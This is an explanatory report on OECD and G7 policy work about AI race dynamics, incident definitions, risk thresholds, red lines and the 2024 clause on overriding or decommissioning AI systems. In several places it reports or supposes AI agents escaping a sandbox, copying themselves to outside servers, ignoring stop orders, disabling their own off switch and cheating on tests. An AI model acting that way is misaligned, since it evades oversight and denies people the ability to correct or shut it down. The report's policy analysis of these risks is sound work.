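At the OECD's March 2023 conference on AI and work, a panel counted a development race among the top risks. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, brought up the race to build the best language model, a race that could, for example, lead companies to exploit patients' data. According to the OECD summary, the solution was to slow progress and adopt safeguards in proportion to the risk. This was a drastic proposal for an economic organization to publish, but it appeared only in a session summary.

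That September, Hamish Hobbs presented a set of undesirable futures. In one, international competition "drives a race to the bottom on AI safety and ethics" and prevents countries from agreeing on shared rules. In another, AI concentrates power in harmful ways. The OECD noted that the early survey results converged on both controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power. Its summary records no discussion of whether these two aims might conflict.

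Both concerns appear in the policy paper of November 2024. In its blog post about the paper, the OECD lists "competitive race dynamics" third among the ten risks. It says companies and countries may put speed before safety, test too little and release harmful systems. The fifth of the ten policy priorities is for governments to agree on global safety standards, so that competition does not lead to unsafe practices.

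Excessive concentration of power is the fifth risk, and preventing it is the ninth priority. The OECD observed that a few companies in a few countries dominate AI development. Some experts feared that such companies could use their control of key systems to gain political power, which might lead to mass surveillance or authoritarian rule.

The first priority is clearer rules on liability. Liability ends the race in the worked example, but the blog post recommends it to reduce uncertainty and build trust, and does not connect it with competition. The third priority, disclosure, could slow the race or speed it up. A developer that learns how thoroughly its rivals test their models may decide that it can be careful too without falling behind. If it learns that a rival's next model is nearly ready, it may hurry, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests.

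Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, discussed this on a panel at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that markets reward companies for speed and scale, and that "occasionally we should slow down", or even pause to test and audit systems, because people will not widely adopt AI they do not trust. His remarks did not commit any government, but he is the OECD's most senior official.

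### The case for more competition

The OECD has usually treated competition as beneficial. Its 2019 Recommendation encouraged competition for trustworthy AI, and its 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives evidence of the benefits. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. Eight developers now offer the best available performance at some price, up from two about three years earlier, and they typically keep that position for only a few months.

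For a hospital or a small manufacturer, this means better tools for less money. The OECD still worried that the market could close to new competitors. In 2023, three companies had 74 percent of the world's cloud computing market, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the chips used in AI. The brief recommends keeping markets "contestable", meaning that new companies can enter and customers can switch.

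BIAC, the business advisory body, made a related argument to the OECD's Competition Committee in *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025). It wrote that followers learn from the risks early adopters take, and that governments should not slow early adopters down to wait for laggards. Choi and colleagues' model supports part of this, since a rival's release can reveal useful information about safety. But BIAC was discussing companies that use AI, such as retailers and banks, and explicitly left out AI infrastructure. A developer that releases a dangerous general-purpose model may harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a shop that adopts a faulty stock-control system mostly harms itself.

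The evidence of healthy competition could also be evidence of a race. If a lead lasts only a few months, a developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose it. The OECD measures quality with an index of performance on common benchmarks, so such a developer would seem only to have fallen behind.

Breaking up concentrated markets could make a race worse. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modeled a race to artificial general intelligence in a working paper summarized by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the model, as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. The policy implications are awkward for the OECD, because the three economists suggest limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough resources to work on both safety and new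 capabilities. With few firms, restricting computing power can backfire, because firms with more of it may use some of it for safety.

But a few companies protected from competition would have the power that the OECD's 2024 paper warned about. Even without rivals, they might release systems too early if they paid for little of the harm they caused.

The two aims do not always conflict. Competition among companies that use AI does not necessarily add developers at the frontier, and being first is worth less when customers can switch easily. The OECD's brief recommends making systems work together because this helps new companies enter, while Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages because this weakens the incentive to rush. A government could serve both purposes by making it easier for a business to move its data and AI agents to another supplier.

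The brief does not make this connection. It discusses safety mainly as something that could slow AI adoption or make it harder to change suppliers. Choi and colleagues found the same gap in reports by several national competition authorities, none of which had systematically studied how competition affects AI safety. They suggest that officials may regard safety as outside their field, or may put the international race first.

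### Whether safety takes time and whether buyers want it

The race argument assumes that precautions delay a release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) defines responsible development to include a willingness to delay a system until there is evidence that it is safe. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, gave an example from aviation at the New Delhi summit. A departing A380 disturbs the air so much that the next aircraft must keep a greater distance. Finding a safe distance took research, tests and simulations, and a distance that is safe in clear weather may not be safe in a thunderstorm.

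However, some safety work also improves the product. A coding agent that cheats on its tests shows a sign of misalignment and frustrates the programmer who pays for it, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Speakers at the March 2023 conference also said that developers don't have to sacrifice quality to make systems explainable. Developers face the most pressure to skimp on precautions that customers would never notice, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

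This also limits how far buyers will reward safety. According to the OECD's 2026 brief, worries about security and safety could increasingly hold back adoption as companies connect AI agents to their computer systems. A bank will pay more for an agent that does not leak its customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people, and it could hardly verify that the chance was lower. Competition can therefore reward reliability and security while doing little about catastrophic risk.

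In the Chicago model, a company may keep racing even when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions of dollars on the technology they fear. But the model is less bleak than the worked example, in which rushing is always the better choice when there is no liability. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

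### Whether governments can coordinate

The OECD's proposed remedy is global safety standards, which require governments to resist the same temptation as companies. A country that enforces strict rules may lose business to one that does not. In September 2023, one member of the futures group cited this as a reason effective regulation needs international cooperation.

The members disagreed over whether nuclear treaties are a useful model. One thought the comparison breaks down quickly because the harms of AI are invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. Verification is probably a more important difference, because inspectors can count warheads or measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hide. *IAEA Solution* (2022) examines another part of the nuclear precedent, a bargain in which countries that accept restraint get access to some of the technology. Such a bargain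 might attract countries without advanced AI, but it would appeal less to the leading countries, which would have to share technology they are racing to keep for themselves.

The OECD is badly placed to arrange a bargain between those leaders. An OECD brief found that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, and China is not a member. At the New Delhi summit, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in AI companies and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described a "cutthroat race" among the top companies. He thought the United States was conflicted because it relied on AI for competitive power.

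Talk of a race can weaken regulation. The AI Now Institute argues that American advocates of faster AI development have used the rivalry with China to resist a slowdown and stronger protections for the public. The OECD's warning about a race could therefore encourage countries to race, if officials overlook its proposal for common standards and conclude that their country must win.

### The antitrust dispute of 2026

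Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for governments, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) argues that competing companies probably need to cooperate to develop AI responsibly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that without coordination, the leading developers may sacrifice safety for the next product.

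On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, and that this would reduce the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

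The plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global slowdown. The plaintiffs saw this as evidence that the coordination had begun months earlier. The statement is also direct testimony from people in the industry that the pressure in the race models is real.

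The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. About a week after the suit, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running them safely. The news appeared in a headline on the same page as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Haste is evidently not always the better choice for a company. But OpenAI stopped after a visible failure, when continuing could have brought lawsuits and embarrassment. Stopping before anything has gone wrong, while rivals continue, would be a harder test.

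In the worked example, an agreement to be careful would raise each developer's payoff from 2 to 3. An agreement to fix prices has the same structure, since all the members gain if they hold back and each is tempted to cheat. The companies' payoffs therefore do not distinguish a safety measure from a cartel. The difference depends on whether the delay protects people outside the agreement from harm or merely gives customers less for their money.

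Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or "at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that work on safety need not wait for a waiver. A waiver would make an agreement lawful but would not enforce it. A developer that broke the agreement while its rival stayed careful would still get a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

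Binding rules for every developer would deal with both problems, and according to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The OECD's 2024 proposal for common safety standards has a similar aim, but an OECD standard is not binding until governments write it into their own laws.

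## Severe harm: incident classes, risk thresholds and red lines

Common safety standards, the OECD's proposed remedy for race dynamics, require some way to decide which harms are severe enough to act on. A government can classify harm after it happens, set a threshold in advance at which duties begin, or ban a use or capability outright. The OECD has worked on all three approaches since 2022 and has made the most progress with classification. Classification is also the least demanding, because governments can agree on how to classify a harm without committing to prevent it.

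### Incidents, hazards and disasters

In November 2022 the Secretariat brought AIGO a working definition of an "AI incident", which it then revised with delegates and outside experts for more than a year. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the result. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

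- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm of either of the other two kinds. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

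An AI system that runs a regional power grid could produce all five:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system orders a needless power cut on one street, and an engineer cancels it in time |
| Serious hazard | An engineer cancels an order that would have cut off a hospital |
| Incident | One street loses power for an hour |
| Serious incident | A power cut stops a patient's ventilator, and the patient dies |
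| Disaster | The region has no power for two weeks and depends on outside help |

Real cases are harder to classify, because Perset and Aranda left each country to decide what counts as "serious". The OECD blog post *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman who lost a large sum to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt. Her financial loss is harm to property, and her distress may be harm to health, so the scam was an incident. One country might call it serious because it ruined her, while another might reserve the word for larger losses.

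Whether an event counts as a disaster also depends on where it happens. A blackout that a large country could manage might overwhelm a small island. The OECD has no class above disaster, so the term covers both a local emergency and human extinction.

Governments had considerable influence over these definitions. Although the OECD labels the document a working paper, delegates from the United States, Japan, Germany and several other countries commented on it before the Digital Policy Committee approved its release in March 2024. Perset and Aranda based the definition of "serious incident" on the European Union's AI Act, and that of "disaster" on definitions by the United Nations and the Red Cross.

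A near-loss of control would be a hazard, because the definition of a hazard includes near misses. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped an isolated test environment. If the agents harmed nobody, the escape was a hazard, and a serious one if it could plausibly have led to deaths or comparable damage. That judgment depends on how plausible loss of control is, which the OECD's experts disagree about. Someone who considers it far-fetched could honestly report the escape as an ordinary hazard or not report it.

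Even a complete loss of control would count as a hazard rather than an incident until it caused harm. Suppose an agent copies itself to computers around the world and nobody can shut it down. If the agent pays for the computers with stolen money, the theft makes the event an incident. If it uses free accounts and does no damage, the event remains a hazard, even though people may never regain control of the agent.

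*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned the definitions into a standard form. The form has 29 questions, chosen from 88 in four existing systems, and seven are mandatory. One of the mandatory questions asks which of the five classes describes the severity of the event. A question about the system's autonomy is optional, and no question asks whether people could still stop the system. The Global Partnership on AI approved the framework in December 2024, so countries outside the OECD, such as India, had a say in it.

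The framework is meant to help governments learn from each other's failures, but it gives no guidance on preventing them. When the framework came out, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database, relied on news reports, so a near miss inside a company would appear there only if journalists heard about it. Perset and colleagues planned to let anyone submit a report, which would help with near misses only if people inside AI companies were willing to report them.

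### Compute, capability and risk

Unlike classifying an event, setting a threshold can oblige a developer to act before harm occurs, because it fixes in advance the point at which the developer must test further, add safeguards or stop. At the futures group's meeting in November 2024, participants used the speed limit as an example. According to the OECD, they thought a threshold might suit cases where risk rises substantially above some value, but not every case.

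The easiest kind of threshold to apply is based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, but the figure does not measure what the model will be able to do.

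A capability threshold is based on what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it can block such requests and protect the model from theft. To test for this ability, it could run a "human uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

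A risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm, which people ultimately care about but which are also the hardest to measure. A government could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. For example, using invented numbers, a government might want the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people to stay below 1 in 10,000. If 100 people attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI, the total chance is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit.

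Now suppose a new model would raise each attacker's chance to 1 in 100,000. The total would rise to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, so the government could treat the ability to give that much help as a capability threshold. If safeguards kept 95 of the 100 attackers from using the model, the total would fall to about 6 in 100,000, which is below the limit, and the developer could release the model.

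But if 1,000 people a year attempted an attack, the same model with the same safeguards would exceed the limit about six times over. Nobody knows how many people would try or how likely they would be to succeed, so a government can set a precise limit and still be unable to tell whether a model exceeds it.

### From the Seoul summit to the OECD's consultation

Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks of an AI model would be unacceptable unless safeguards were in place. The agreement left room for a developer to exceed a threshold if its safeguards were good enough, although Computer Weekly headlined its report *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Sixteen AI companies made a similar commitment.

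The OECD opened a public consultation two months later, on July 26. The Secretariat announced it in *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024) on behalf of the three co-chairs of the futures group, and listed the Seoul commitments first among the recent developments behind it. The Secretariat acknowledged that some people considered existing compute thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and that nobody could enforce the companies' promises. It asked six open questions, including whether compute was a suitable measure and what should happen when a system exceeds a threshold. It extended the deadline from September 10 to October 1. The Secretariat said the answers would inform further research and advice, but did not promise a threshold.

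In September and October, the OECD also ran an expert survey with the British research organization GovAI and researchers at Oxford. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of both exercises in August 2025. Three of the six authors worked for the OECD, including Karine Perset, the head of its AI unit. Unlike the paper on incidents, this white paper does not record approval by any committee of governments.

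### What the experts agreed on

The survey had 166 participants, who could rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These statements had the highest and lowest average scores:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
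| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, its developer should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should keep up with the state of the art | 1.47 |
| Authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
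| AI companies should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Most of these results concern procedure. The participants wanted thresholds that outsiders could check and authorities could enforce, and they preferred that panels of governments, companies, researchers and other groups set them. They were much less certain about what should happen when a system exceeds a threshold. They gave an average score of 0.00 to the statement that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically prevent a system's release. None of the 98 statements proposed a specific number or named a specific dangerous ability, so the survey could not have produced agreement on where any threshold should lie.

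Participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be based on training compute, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The next most divisive statements were about using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development, and about setting separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download. Even these disagreements were moderate, since an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement would have given a standard deviation of about 2.

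The disagreement over compute was partly between business and everyone else. Private-sector participants slightly opposed using compute to select systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while others supported it (0.79). The gap on open models was similar. Private-sector participants also agreed less strongly that a company should notify an independent public body when its system exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33). These differences fit companies' interest in avoiding extra duties, but some participants may have known more about the weaknesses of compute as a measure. About 25 people said they worked in the private sector, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

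Participants broadly agreed that compute should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). They disagreed mainly about whether compute was good enough for a first screening.

### What this sample can show

The survey shows what a group of people close to the OECD thought in the fall of 2024. Of the 379 invitations, 268 went to members of the OECD's expert network and 111 to AI researchers outside it. Only 116 people finished the survey. Nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States. The participants who agreed to be named included Yoshua Bengio, employees of Microsoft and Google, and OECD staff.

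Such a sample probably overstates support for thresholds. People who join an OECD network are likely to see value in international rules, and somebody who considers thresholds useless has little reason to rate 98 statements about them. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have suggested that thresholds were desirable. Schuett had also co-written a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, which was the source that participants in the public consultation recommended most often.

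The disagreements are therefore better evidence than the agreements. If people who were mostly willing to work with thresholds could not agree on the role of compute, governments with less in common are unlikely to find agreement easier.

The public consultation partly remedied this, since anyone could answer its questions in their own words. But it drew only 45 participants, many of them specialists, including Bengio, futures group co-chair Francesca Rossi, and people who wrote prominent papers for and against compute thresholds. At least three people took part in both exercises.

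### Objections and replies

In the consultation, 25 participants objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. Fourteen warned that a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date, because developers learn to do more with less compute. One pointed out that a low threshold would burden too many models, while a high one would have no practical effect.

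Defenders replied that compute was easy to quantify and let regulators act before a model was finished. One added that a compute threshold singles out rich developers and spares small ones. Most commonly, participants thought compute should be combined with other measures (26 held this view), while three thought it was sufficient by itself and four strongly opposed using it. Combining measures answers the objection that compute is a poor proxy, provided that regulators use compute only to select models for testing. The objection about obsolescence remains, because an efficient but dangerous model might never be selected.

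Other participants doubted that risk thresholds were practical. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. The experts in the survey shared this concern (1.23) and were even more worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They favored accredited outside auditors as a safeguard (1.28). Auditors can catch a company that hides test results, but they cannot provide a reliable estimate of the probability of harm if none exists.

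The most basic objection was that thresholds may be the wrong tool. Some participants argued that risk depends on how people use a system and how systems interact, but most of the survey was about individual models. Four said the survey's format did not suit anyone who rejected its assumptions. Schuett and colleagues replied that participants could also comment in their own words, and that the consultation was more open. Participants generally agreed that not all thresholds should be based on models, and 14 people in the consultation suggested thresholds based on where a system is used and how many people it reaches.

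That last suggestion matters to companies that build products on other companies' models. Many of these companies belong to trade associations, such as ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology businesses. *Comments of ACT*, a letter of less than a page, supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" of advanced AI. It does not argue for or against thresholds or mention compute. ACT asks the OECD to align its work with two ACT documents, a set of policy principles and a framework that divides responsibility for medical AI among developers, distributors, health care providers and users.

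The letter does not apply its idea of shared responsibility to thresholds, but the idea is relevant to them. Suppose a five-person company uses a large company's model in an app that summarizes medical records. A compute threshold would put the duties on the model's developer, which can afford them. A threshold based on use and reach might require the small company to test a model it did not train and cannot inspect. ACT's members could reasonably ask that each company answer only for what it controls. But the app's maker knows best how doctors will use the app, so it has to take on some duties.

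Schuett and colleagues list both of the letter's signatories as participants, but the letter takes no position on most of the questions they analyzed. A count of responses can therefore include associations that did not tell the OECD where they think a threshold should be.

### Nuclear and aviation practice

The OECD's AI unit and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, continued the discussion at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several nonprofits. The OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes the session.

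Both industries use numerical risk thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. At that rate, airlines that together fly 50 million hours a year would expect such a failure about once every 20 years. The threshold gives engineers a target and shows the public how much risk the regulator accepts.

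Participants thought it would be hard to set such a number for advanced AI. The systems are new and keep changing, so there are few records of past failures, and their many uses make it hard to list what could go wrong. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for decades of accident data, but a reactor has one main job, and engineers can study how its pumps and valves fail. A general-purpose model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and people may use it for things its developer never considered.

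Nuclear and aviation practice contributed a way of thinking about thresholds more than a specific number. Setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, a value judgment that a precise figure can hide. The participants concluded that governments, developers, researchers and the public should all help set thresholds.

They also noted that AI developers had begun to set capability thresholds for similar dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. Some warned against applying the same standard to all of them, since cybercrime is well documented and the risks of autonomy are newer. This caution is reasonable, but a regulator who required equally strong evidence for every danger would act last on loss of control, where delay could do the most harm. The session ended without a proposed threshold, and the organizers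 left open what should happen when a system crosses one.

### What happened to the red lines

A red line is a prohibition, but people disagree about what it should prohibit. Schuett and colleagues defined it as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. The OECD's November 2024 policy paper applied the term to uses of AI. In a blog post about the paper, the OECD wrote that "red line" applications, such as those that could severely infringe human rights, "should be explicitly banned". The paper itself was milder, asking governments to "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" such uses, according to DataGuidance's *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy*.

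The difference matters for loss of control. A ban on uses restricts what people do with AI, such as running a mass surveillance system. It would not cover an agent that copies itself to another server against its operator's wishes, because nobody used it for that purpose. A ban on the capability to self-copy would cover the agent, but it would also rule out a harmless system that could copy itself and never did.

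On the day the paper appeared, the futures group discussed a project called "AI Red Lines in High-Risk Industries". According to the OECD's summary, the project was meant to review existing prohibitions and identify new ones that were technically achievable and politically feasible. One expert thought it timely because the first bans in the EU's AI Act would take effect in February 2025, but also wanted to examine whether bans would block useful applications. Member governments of the Global Partnership on AI were reviewing the proposal at the same time.

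The red-lines project seems to have gone no further. The OECD appears not to have published a report on the subject since then, and no public document explains why. The group turned to scenarios, and the OECD published a paper on AI agents, the subject of another of the three proposals. The head of the partnership's Tokyo center had presented all three, but the center worked on other things. Under the partnership's 2025 plan, it was to organize an "innovation workshop", according to the ITU Association of Japan (2025). NICT, its host institute, says in *SAFE Project* that the center's core mission is to support a project on the safety of generative AI, which is closer to the third proposal, on safety by design. Governments may have rejected the red-lines project, or the experts may have preferred other work.

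In September 2025 a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The OECD published a guest post supporting the call, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, with a disclaimer that the opinions were not its own. The post distinguishes bans on certain human uses of AI from bans on certain actions by AI systems, which apply even when someone instructs the system to take them.

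The post acknowledges that a ban on "power-seeking" would have to distinguish a system that wants more computing power to finish a legitimate task from one that is gaining influence it should not have. A ban on self-copying is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. This fits the World Economic Forum (2025) view that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified, and the same everywhere. But even with a clear definition, developers would have to prove that their systems will never cross the line, and the post concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot. The campaigners argue that a regulator should base the standard on what people need to be safe, and make developers change their designs if they cannot meet it. Under a strict reading, that would keep today's leading models off the market, so governments that rely on those models are unlikely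 to accept it.

People from the OECD were among 76 experts from 16 countries who took part in a closed session on red lines in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants discussed prohibiting models from changing themselves while in operation, and denying them direct access to the hardware they run on or to large financial services. Some objected that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary, since developers already use AI to improve AI and there is no obvious point at which this becomes dangerous. The ideas had notable support but no consensus. In July 2026 Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights group, was still urging governments to commit to red lines.

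The Future Society, the nonprofit that organized the session, argues that incident reports could provide evidence for where to draw such lines. For instance, if several companies reported agents that tried to copy themselves, regulators would know which behavior to prohibit and how to test for it. The OECD's classification would then help prevent harm, but only from dangers that first appear in a mild form.

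### Whether the OECD has a threshold of its own

No public OECD document sets a numerical threshold for AI risk or names a capability that should trigger duties. When OECD staff cite compute figures, they are describing European and American rules. The G7's code of conduct, which companies report on through the OECD, lists risks to assess but sets no limit for any of them.

There are practical reasons for this. Governments on the OECD Council would have to agree on a number by consensus, and did not revise the 2019 principles for five years. A compute threshold could be obsolete long before they updated it. A capability threshold would last longer, but governments would first have to agree on tests, and the surveyed experts thought existing tests were too limited to make this easy.

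Most survey participants thought intergovernmental organizations should contribute (1.19), but the survey did not ask whether an organization like the OECD should set thresholds. The OECD could contribute without choosing a numerical threshold for AI models. For example, it could help governments agree on when an incident becomes "serious", a question that Perset and Aranda left for further discussion.

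## The wording that governments agreed to

Experts and OECD staff wrote most of the organization's publications on extreme risks from AI. The texts that governments accepted are milder. The most important is the revised Recommendation on AI, which ministers adopted on May 3, 2024. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the OECD's 2026 guidance on managing AI risks address similar concerns and are written for companies.

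### The override clause

The revision grew out of the five-year report that the Council had requested in 2019. The digital committee and AIGO prepared the report, dated April 24, 2024, and proposed changes to the text. In discussing the safety principle, the OECD referred to the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it described as a key topic at the AI Safety Summit in Britain the previous November. It suggested that, in light of this risk, the principle could call for ways to override, repair or decommission systems "that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Nine days later, ministers adopted a clause in almost the same words, but it did not mention the risk of losing control.

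| Subject | Principle 1.4 in 2019 | Principle 1.4 since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic standard | Systems function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, extended to "safety and/or security risks" |
| Override and shutdown | Nothing | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour" |
| Reliable information | Nothing | Mechanisms, where technically feasible, to strengthen "information integrity" while respecting free expression |
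| Traceability | Included | Moved to the accountability principle |
| Risk management | Included | Moved to the accountability principle and expanded |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines. A pharmacist overrides the agent by cancelling an order, and the agent stops trying to place it. The supplier repairs the agent by correcting the fault that led to the order. The hospital decommissions the agent by retiring it for good. The word "safely", which was not in the April proposal, matters here because patients still need medicines, so the hospital must have another way to order them before it switches the agent off.

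The clause covers a case that the 2019 text did not cover well, where an agent ignores an order to stop and copies itself to a rented server. An operator who has no working way to stop such an agent now clearly fails to meet principle 1.4. The clause applies regardless of why the agent ignores the order, so governments could agree on it without settling the dispute over artificial general intelligence.

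The Principles thus include a safeguard against loss of control without naming that danger. The duty is preventive and offers no guidance on what to do after people have lost control.

The duty is also loosely worded. The Recommendation defines neither "undue harm" nor "undesired behaviour", and the second phrase covers a rude chatbot as well as an agent that evades shutdown. An official thinking of the chatbot will probably ask for a way for users to complain. The words "as appropriate", another addition to the April proposal, let each country or company decide when it needs a mechanism. Ministers also did not say who must provide one. They wrote that mechanisms "should be in place", whereas the accountability principle is addressed directly to "AI actors". If a small company builds a product on a large developer's model, each could assume that the other has provided the off switch.

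The text also does not require anyone to test the mechanism against a capable system. A stop command that works in a demonstration would seem to satisfy the clause, even if an agent with access to its own settings could disable it. The OECD comes slightly closer to the original concern in its background notes to the Recommendation. It describes the purpose of the change as letting people override or retire systems safely "by human interaction", a phrase the clause does not include.

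### The revision's other concerns

Loss of control was a minor theme in the 2024 update. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new versions and counted three new provisions. Two are about false or unreliable information. The second principle now includes a duty to address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", and the safety principle has a related provision on information integrity. The third new provision is the override clause.

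Other changes address misuse, unintended uses, and risks to intellectual property and labor rights. Under the revised text, developers should disclose what their systems can and cannot do. Ministers also added references to environmental sustainability, responsible business conduct, and compatible rules across countries.

Ministers made a small change relevant to control in the second principle, replacing "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". Oversight includes supervising a system that makes its own decisions, so the term suits AI agents better.

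Moving risk management to the accountability principle mainly reorganized the text, since the OECD had concluded that risk management applied to every principle, not just safety. But the move also changed which principles national rules fall under. Giardini and Fritz match 74 types of regulatory requirement to the Principles. After the revision, the share under accountability rose to 32 percent, while the share under safety fell.

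The OECD (2024) announced the revision as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. Its press release listed the override clause among the main changes, under "safety concerns". The real-world harms it described were bias and discrimination, disinformation, and the distortion of public debate and markets.

The OECD blog post *Evolving with innovation* went further in separating the Principles from speculation. It says the Principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies by other means, such as horizon scanning. A disclaimer says the opinions in the post are its authors' own. Their description fits most of the revision but not the override clause, which the OECD had proposed because of a danger that many people would call hypothetical.

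In their replies to the OECD's questionnaire, governments widely considered the "governance" of advanced AI the most important and urgent priority. They also considered it important to align AI systems' objectives with human values, though less so than responsible use and the safety of people. But the revised Principles contain neither the word "alignment" nor any provision specific to the most advanced models.

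### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

Some of the same governments had already agreed to more specific language. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process to deal with generative AI. That October, they welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers, which built on work by their ministers (G7, 2023).

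The code is therefore a G7 text, not an OECD one, although the OECD supported the process with work on generative AI that drew on a questionnaire to G7 members. The OECD later reused some of the questions in its own survey for the revision of its AI Principles. The G7 presented the code as building on those Principles. The code also drew on companies' earlier promises. The American developer Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* that the code built on commitments made at the White House in July 2023.

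The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of eleven actions. Under the first, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should test it in secure environments at several stages, especially before release, and use independent outside testers as well as their own staff. The G7 then lists dangers that deserve attention in these tests.

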